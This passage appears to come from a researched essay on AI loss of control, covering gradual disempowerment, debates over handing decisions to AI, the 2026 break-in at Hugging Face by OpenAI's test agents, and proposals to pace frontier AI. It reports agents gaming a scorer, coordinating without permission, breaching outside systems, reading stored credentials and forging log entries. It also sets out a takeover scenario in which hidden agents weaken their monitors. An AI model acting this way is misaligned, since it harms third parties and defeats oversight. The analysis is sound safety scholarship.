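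Christiano disputed this in an exchange with Critch. He asked why a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would maximise production at their expense. If food and oxygen were running short, an aligned system would work to secure them. In Critch's story, the companies' true objectives are also opaque products of training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive, then find that the meetings slow the company down and tell the AI to act alone. The AI obeys, and the company drifts a little further from what the board would have wanted. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up oversight, but they fail to agree. Small imperfections also add up. A system that chooses correctly 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of making ten thousand independent choices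 without an error.

Christiano seems right that the extinction at the end of Critch's story requires some AI systems to be seriously misaligned, or people to stop caring about their own survival. But the earlier loss of oversight requires neither, as the furniture retailer example shows.

### Hendrycks and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) offers a reason why alignment might not last. Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, that varies and is copied, as long as some variants are copied more than others, and AI systems meet these conditions. Companies will copy the systems that help them compete, and Hendrycks expects these to be "selfish", meaning that they expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI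 system that helps people build more intelligent successors that people understand less well, which could happen without anyone involved wishing harm.

Hendrycks (2024) concludes in lecture slides that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection". On this view, even if a developer solved alignment in the laboratory, aligned systems could still lose to less ethical ones. Lasting control would then require restraining competition.

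The biological comparison leaves out selective breeding, which has made dogs more obedient than wolves. Selection favours whatever traits the selector wants, and customers may well want obedient AI. Hendrycks's argument is stronger where buyers reward something else, such as speed or profit, and cannot easily see what they are giving up. It is strongest if AI systems begin choosing and designing other AI systems.

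### Why people might not simply stop

Aligned AI could tell people where they were heading and advise them to stop, but the retailer's AI did roughly that and it didn't help, because no company gains by stopping alone. Aligned AI could also draft an agreement, find terms that every company would accept and check that they all kept to it. Critch thinks this kind of bargaining needs new research, and points out that competition law already makes it hard for companies to agree to hold back. The objection has some force because aligned AI would make a solution easier to find, but people would still have to want one and have institutions able to adopt it.

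Owners and voters would also keep their legal powers. Shareholders could dismiss a board, and parliament could tax an automated industry or break it up. Christiano replies that such powers can stop working. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that automated forces ignore it. But that reply depends on misalignment. If automated courts and police faithfully enforced the law, owners would stay in charge of what they owned. Christiano said in the AXRP interview that with truly secure property, people could ignore the competition and live quietly on their own land. Most people own too little to do that. Faithful enforcement would protect their vote, but the value of the vote depends on whether governments still have reasons to respect it.

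Another objection is that markets and states have competed for centuries, and machines have replaced people in one trade after another, yet people still run the world. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every earlier competitor needed human workers, customers and soldiers. A mill owner who replaced weavers with looms still had to hire people to run the looms. AI might replace people in nearly everything, and nobody has seen a society that can do without people, so the past is limited evidence of either safety or danger.

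The reply works only if AI replaces people in nearly everything. As long as a few essential tasks still need people, those workers can bargain and strike. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that adoption takes decades, long enough for laws to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, cautions that "gradual" here means only slower than the standard story of sudden takeover. Without data to settle the matter, these writers rely on imagined futures and historical comparisons, which show that the mechanism is possible but not how likely it is.

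Some critics accept the prediction but question whether the outcome would be so bad. They compare it to industrialization, which took power from Europe's aristocrats. Many aristocrats went on living well, and few people today regret the change. But their power went to other people, whom later laws had to treat as citizens, whereas in the AI case it would go to AI systems or to the few people who own them.

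### Handing over decisions on purpose

In the scenarios so far, people lose control without choosing to. In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether some people in the industry *want* to give it up. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. The sources were people familiar with internal discussions, so readers cannot tell how many employees hold this view. The reasoning, which resembles the case for self-driving cars, is that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over those decisions would lead to deaths.

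In remarks collected by Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

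Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said rule by AI, like autocracy, would be wrong even if it were more efficient, and that AI should answer to democratic processes. Mills's follow-up report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), says Amodei distinguished governing, which he would not hand to AI, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view was mixed. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Axios stood by its reporting, and Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine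 human oversight.

Despite their quarrel, Amodei and Altman both reject government by AI, and both run companies that sell AI able to do more and more work alone. Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single task, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt it would hold for thousands of tasks at once. A country could automate its tax assessments, court filings, news and policing one by one, each for good reasons, without ever voting to let AI govern. Amodei says he might accept some limits, such as slowing some uses of AI so that workers can adapt and restricting how independently AI builds its successors. These would address part of the problem, but they would be hard for one company to adopt alone.

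Others expect a handover without welcoming it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that the industry agrees on this future because people think it "inevitable", not because they think it good. Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views, adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who sees rule by a benevolent AI as the only option left once superintelligence exists. He does not prefer it, but he fears extinction more.

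### Whether control given up willingly is lost

Whether people have lost control depends on whether they can take it back, not on why they gave it up. A passenger in a self-driving car has handed over the driving but can still change the destination or tell the car to stop. A country that let AI write its budget would be in a similar position as long as its officials could overrule the AI, knew enough to judge when they should, and could write a budget without it.

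Those abilities may fade with disuse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Christiano told AXRP that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because almost everyone active in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them to. People might also pass the last chance to turn back without noticing. In Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell describes an early, hard-to-see threshold after which people have less time before they lose control than they need to solve the control problem. Delegation can therefore become a loss of control years later, without any further decision.

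It is also rare for everyone affected to consent. The retailer's directors agreed to drop the checks, but its staff and customers did not. A majority might vote to give AI permanent authority over their country, and their grandchildren would then have lost control without agreeing to it, with no way to vote to take it back.

Competition makes it harder to say that a handover of control to AI is voluntary. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A government that adopted them for that reason would have chosen them, but it might have preferred that neither side had them. A hospital that let AI diagnose patients because it made fewer mistakes would do so even if it had no rivals. Ending competition could therefore prevent the government's handover but not the hospital's. The hospital's patients would be safer only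 as long as doctors could still tell when the AI was wrong.

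## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a separate run of an AI model, working on a task by itself with software tools. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and the company took a week to notice the break-in. This loss of control took days, not years as in the previous section's scenarios, and it left detailed records.

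On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### A test that turned into an attack

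OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The test's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to break into in the intended way. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off some safeguards and let many agents work far longer than its customers' agents can.

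OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for others in a shared internal service. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

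The agents were trying to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then worked mostly on fooling this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by handing in the flag, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

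Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code and some internal data. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. On 19 July, agents got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The agents divided up the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the results. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% joined in. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Another agent refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private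 dataset because it judged that this would manipulate a real person. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The attack would probably count as a Deviation, the mildest degree of loss of control on the scale from the first section, because the harm was limited and people contained it within days of noticing. Nothing in either report suggests that OpenAI's staff had lost the ability to switch the agents off, but the staff did not know they needed to.

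### What the investigators could see

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though they had planned for only two days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

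OpenAI set the dates to be investigated and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how good OpenAI's safeguards were. These omissions matter here because race pressure would be most likely to affect how a company trains its models and guards against their failures. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

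Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. The broad outline is still fairly reliable, since OpenAI investigated separately and Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself. Finer details, such as the agents' motives, are less certain. An automated search found no agent that tried to alert a human, but it could have missed a case.

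The two reports do not quite agree about whether agents falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received, though the two teams may have been describing different logs. These entries were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler false entries. The agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only weak and rare signs that they meant to deceive people.

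### Reward hacking inside one company

The attack supports the view that loss of control is a separate danger from the AI race, because no rival was among its immediate causes. OpenAI traces the attack largely to reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. After the attack, OpenAI searched its records and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model.

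The habit of sending messages seems to have grown in a similar way. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this behaviour over to situations where they were supposed to work alone. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during the same training run.

A developer with no competitors could make all these mistakes, since it would have the same imperfect rewards and would still want agents that cooperate and persist with difficult work. Reward hacking is also older than the present commercial race. OpenAI compares the attack with the boat-racing program described earlier, an example from about ten years ago. The main change since then is that AI systems can do more when they look for a shortcut.

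The attack also provides some evidence for instrumental convergence. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that 66 had a broader interest in login credentials or shared computers. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the group.

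However, several agents risked or ended their own runs to help others, often after concluding that they could no longer pass their own test. This fits the theory, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal. But the agents' goal was to pass a test, and the investigators did not report any attempt to gain lasting power over people.

A race could still have contributed indirectly, by affecting how quickly OpenAI trained the model and how carefully it watched for trouble.

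### Missed warnings and the question of haste

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before or during the attack. The following dates come from its two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
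| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
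| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff investigated and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It was already monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had focused on AI that helped its own programmers rather than on research tests. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. The company is also defining who must be told about such behaviour and who may stop a test, which suggests that this was not clear enough before. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

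These are documented failures of monitoring, communication and judgement. OpenAI does not attribute any of them to haste, a shortage of staff or pressure from competitors, and it does not explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Its silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company has little reason to volunteer that it was rushing. The outside investigators could not provide the missing explanation because their remit did not cover safeguards or training.

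Some commentators blame the race. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the incident shows how reckless OpenAI is becoming as it tries to stay at the cutting edge. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to this kind of incident, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests. If that is right, OpenAI knew more than its own account suggests. Newport's explanation is plausible, but he is inferring OpenAI's motive. A company might ignore a warning because it is in a hurry, but also because it disagrees or because the warning never reaches the right person.

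How much the race is to blame depends on what OpenAI would have done if it had not been in a hurry. If an unhurried OpenAI would have had a 70% chance of stopping the test after the June warning, and the attack was otherwise certain, then the race accounts for 70% of the risk of the attack. Reward hacking would account for nearly all of the same risk, because agents that were not trying to cheat would have had no reason to break into Hugging Face. If an unhurried OpenAI would have been just as likely to miss the warning, the race's share would be close to zero.

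OpenAI's response to the attack shows that a company can slow down despite competition. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its next major model, Astra, which it has since released. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to pace capabilities when necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since cited the attack in arguing for a slower pace, as the next section describes. But stopping after a public scandal is easier to justify to investors than stopping because of an ambiguous alert, so OpenAI's response is weak evidence of how it normally weighs speed against safety.

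State investigations may produce better evidence about race pressure than either published report provides. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and Axios reports that other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could include messages showing why staff kept the test running.

The public may not learn of every such incident. Fortune (2026) reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. Representative Pat Ryan said the company had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of similar cases. A similar case became public in September, when the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the hijacking of a German wiki to it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models within 15 days, or two days for the gravest.

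### Bad security or misaligned agents

Many security specialists saw the attack as a human failure rather than a sign of dangerous AI. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, objected to the phrase "rogue agent" and blamed people who had failed to control their software. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said the attack was noisy and relied on old techniques that any capable human team could have used. Jason Keirstead, an executive at a security company, told The Stack that one of the connections OpenAI had given its isolated agents was unnecessary. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the engineering professor Daniel Alabi faults OpenAI for assessing the risk only at the start, even though a long task can create new risks as it goes on.

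Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them tried to cheat or why they carried on after recognising that they were outside their task. Most software does not look for a way around a barrier when it cannot finish a job. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack with familiar measures, such as removing a connection or reading its alerts more carefully, the remaining risk from agents like these may be small. However, OpenAI reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, so even a well-run company might not have closed every route.

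The social scientist Hannes Cools objected to blaming the AI. In a Philadelphia Inquirer article (2026) published the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, he pointed out that people had decided to switch off safeguards and said the AI had followed specific instructions. The first point holds up, but the second looks weaker now because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in the same article, stressed that the system had carried out the attack by itself. Cools and Shea-Blymyer can both be right, since people created the conditions and the agents chose what to do in them.

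OpenAI's follow-up experiments partly support the engineering view. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software it ordinarily uses in its products, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. But if a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent was enough to start the message board. The number of agents a company runs therefore matters as well as how often each one misbehaves.

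### Similar failures elsewhere and influence between agents

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

Similar failures at several companies suggest a common cause. It may be a technical problem that any developer would face, since these companies train their models in broadly similar ways. Another possibility is that competition leads them all to neglect the same precautions. Similar incidents at a developer under no commercial or political pressure would favor the technical explanation, but no such developer is building the most capable AI.

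It is also unclear how much the agents influenced one another. Nearly every agent on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents that found the board were often already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have misbehaved without it.

Some evidence does suggest that the agents influenced one another. In the automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 aimed to help other agents. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment behind the attack, one of which is that agents adopted one another's goals. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

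This kind of influence would be easy to miss in tests of one agent at a time. A developer might find that an agent cheats in only 2% of tests and judge it safe enough to use. If the developer then runs hundreds of copies that can see one another's work, one early cheat could spread to many of them. Like the attack, this problem does not depend on competition between developers. But companies competing to automate more work have a reason to run more agents together, which gives bad behavior more chances to spread.

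### From these agents to far more capable ones

Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, considers the attack far more serious than any misalignment incident made public before it. Six months earlier, typical cases had involved single agents that altered a test or looked up an answer. Compared with those cases, she feels the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expects the best agents to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027.

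Cotra does not predict a takeover by that date. In the scenario she describes, hidden agents would first weaken the systems meant to catch them and win over newer models. The company would keep giving the agents computing power and more of its work until they controlled its AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems. Competition could matter a great deal in the later steps, because a company afraid of falling behind would be slower to stop using agents it had begun to distrust.

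Cotra's "more than halfway" is a personal impression, since there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover. The attack provides the least evidence for the step she worries about most. The agents seldom tried to hide from people, and in their reasoning they wrote openly about cheating. Cotra answers that they were concentrating on the automated scorer and could have put the same effort into deceiving humans. That is a reasonable warning about their abilities, but it does not show that they would try to deceive people.

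A model can be badly misaligned but too weak to cause a catastrophe. To the extent that today's AI has done little serious harm because its capabilities are limited, its record is a poor guide to how a much stronger system would behave.

The incidents show that agents trained by a leading company can knowingly go beyond their task, cooperate on a large scale without permission and escape notice for days. Before 2026, such behaviour had arguably appeared only in theory or in artificial demonstrations. Sceptics can still argue that the developers did not set out to build dangerous agents and have since found ways to make them much safer.

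Nobody can calculate from these cases how often a far more capable system would try to take power. Better training might remove the habits that led to the attack, and greater ability might help a system understand what its developers want. But greater ability might equally help it find shortcuts nobody foresaw or hide its plans. OpenAI's new monitoring relies heavily on models writing down their reasoning where people can read it. If more capable models stopped recording it honestly, the monitoring's success with today's agents would offer little reassurance. Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the failures somebody noticed.

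If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, developers remove that protection whenever they build more capable ones. Developers would do so sooner in a race. A developer without rivals would remove it too, but could wait until it had better reasons to trust its systems.

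## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and how it was received

In the summer of 2026, people who build the most advanced AI began asking for ways to slow it down. They called this "pacing the frontier", which means limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI grow so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. By mid-September, the heads of several competing companies had endorsed the idea and President Trump had rejected it.

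### From an open letter to a resignation

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and all of them worked at companies building frontier models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among them. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that the number later passed 1,300.

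*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the signatories, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

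The letter concerned both loss of control and the race. It addressed automated AI development, or recursive self-improvement, which could produce new systems faster than people learn to control them, whoever was in charge. The signatories turned to a government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which also appears in models of the race. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic says that a real slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

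The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The first post drew more than 170 million views in little over a week.

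Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk of extinction within ten years at above 10%. This is well below MIRI's figure of more than 90%, but it came from someone whose job is to prevent that outcome. Hubinger's estimate is for the current world, in which companies are racing, so it is closer to the first section's p1, the risk with a race, than to p0, the risk without one. It doesn't show how much of the risk he attributes to haste, which could be nearly all of it or hardly any.

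Coxon blames the race more clearly. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports Coxon's view that the two companies care more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. But the race would alarm Coxon less if the companies seemed to know how to control what they are building.

### How Amodei relates the two dangers

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He names three serious risks: losing control of AI systems, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He says a commercial "race to the bottom" can make these risks "more acute". Amodei therefore treats the race as an amplifier, as Grey and Segerie do in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and loss of control as a danger in its own right.

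Two developments changed his mind about the pace. First, AI had begun to speed up AI research, at Anthropic and elsewhere. He thinks progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That much damage is at least a hundred times the upper limit for a Deviation on the scale from the first section, so it would count as bounded loss of control or worse.

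Both developments could happen without a rival. Amodei points out that Anthropic and other companies have had similar, less severe incidents, and says every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own. In his account, competition matters because it determines how much time a company takes to fix such problems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

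If that is correct, little risk remains when a developer is careful, and most of the danger comes from carelessness, which a race encourages. Amodei therefore appears to attribute more of the risk to the race than his list of dangers suggests. MIRI's researchers would agree with him that loss of control is a separate danger, but they would expect even a careful company to fail with today's methods.

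Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The two disagree about whether the same kind of careful management would be enough for superintelligence, and Amodei's own example of a more capable swarm shows how quickly the problem might grow.

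### Racing to the top

Amodei also believes competition can make AI safer. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and others copy it. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the new employee to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

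Ending all competition would remove this pressure too. The attributable fraction from the first section measures only a race's net effect. If a race made companies careless in some ways and careful in others, its share of the risk could be smaller than its worst effects suggest.

But Amodei admits that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore also racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top. Higher standards don't justify the added speed if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the safest company's practices are woefully inadequate. The recruitment example shows that rivals copy practices that help them hire, but it is weaker evidence that they would copy one that delayed them by several months.

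### Three steps towards a slower pace

Amodei proposed three steps in September. They need not happen in strict order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

| Step | What it involves | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with much the same access as employees. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods | Loss of control |
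| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The race between companies |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | The race between states |

Embedded evaluators would be useful even if a company had no competitors, because they might notice a problem its own staff had missed or explained away. They could examine training as well as finished models, which matters because OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face largely to habits its agents had learned in training. Evaluators would also make the other steps easier, because a company is more likely to keep to a speed limit if someone trustworthy can confirm that its rivals are doing the same.

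Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, calls this the first time a laboratory had promised to act without waiting for others, but describes the measures as modest. The promise made Anthropic easier to inspect but did not by itself oblige it to slow down.

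Competition law makes agreements among companies difficult, and Amodei says that some of the most useful ones would require government support.

The value of a slower pace depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability and used it for alignment research. He is thus optimistic that lessons from weaker AI will carry over to stronger AI, which is disputed.

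### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align each one and put safeguards in place, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues for continuing because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that people can build AI safely.

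Only the argument about authoritarian states depends on a race. Without that argument, Amodei would still want to continue, because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and thinks delay is harmful. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A developer with no competitors who shared these views would also have a reason to hurry.

Amodei's position depends mostly on his belief that AI can be built safely. Someone who accepted his other two reasons but thought that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would not want a democracy to build it either. MIRI thinks this, and so calls for a worldwide ban. Amodei and MIRI therefore disagree about policy largely because they disagree about residual risk.

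Amodei has changed his mind about whether slowing down is possible. Puel notes that in January 2026 Amodei considered it fundamentally impossible, since autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. He changed his position in September because the danger had grown. He did not show that autocracies had become more willing to cooperate, so much of his plan consists of steps that democracies can take first.

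### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned from promises by companies to legislation. He proposed that a law on frontier AI should contain at least five elements:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier.

Risk assessment, testing and evaluators mainly address loss of control, since a developer with no rivals would need them just as much. The limit on recursive self-improvement is also mainly about control, because people might not be able to check AI that improved itself at full speed. It would also address competition, since automating research is an obvious way to get ahead. Pacing addresses the race most directly. Putting all five measures into law would also ease race pressure within a country, because every company would face the same delay. The MIT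 researchers expect safety rules in general to have this effect.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Liability can make a company more careful with or without a race, but it works by making the company pay after the harm is done. No company could pay for the permanent loss of human control, so Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation as well.

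### Agreement from rivals and Karpf's objection

Sam Altman replied to the September essay on the day it appeared. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. Trent reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

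Public agreement between such determined competitors is notable, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely support a joint slowdown and still race until there is one. Altman's promise about evaluators is more informative because outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere and accepts his description of the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that an industry should not police itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government power, he expects the evaluators' relationship with AI companies to be closer to that of Arthur Andersen with Enron. Arthur Andersen was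 the accounting firm that approved the energy company's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed.

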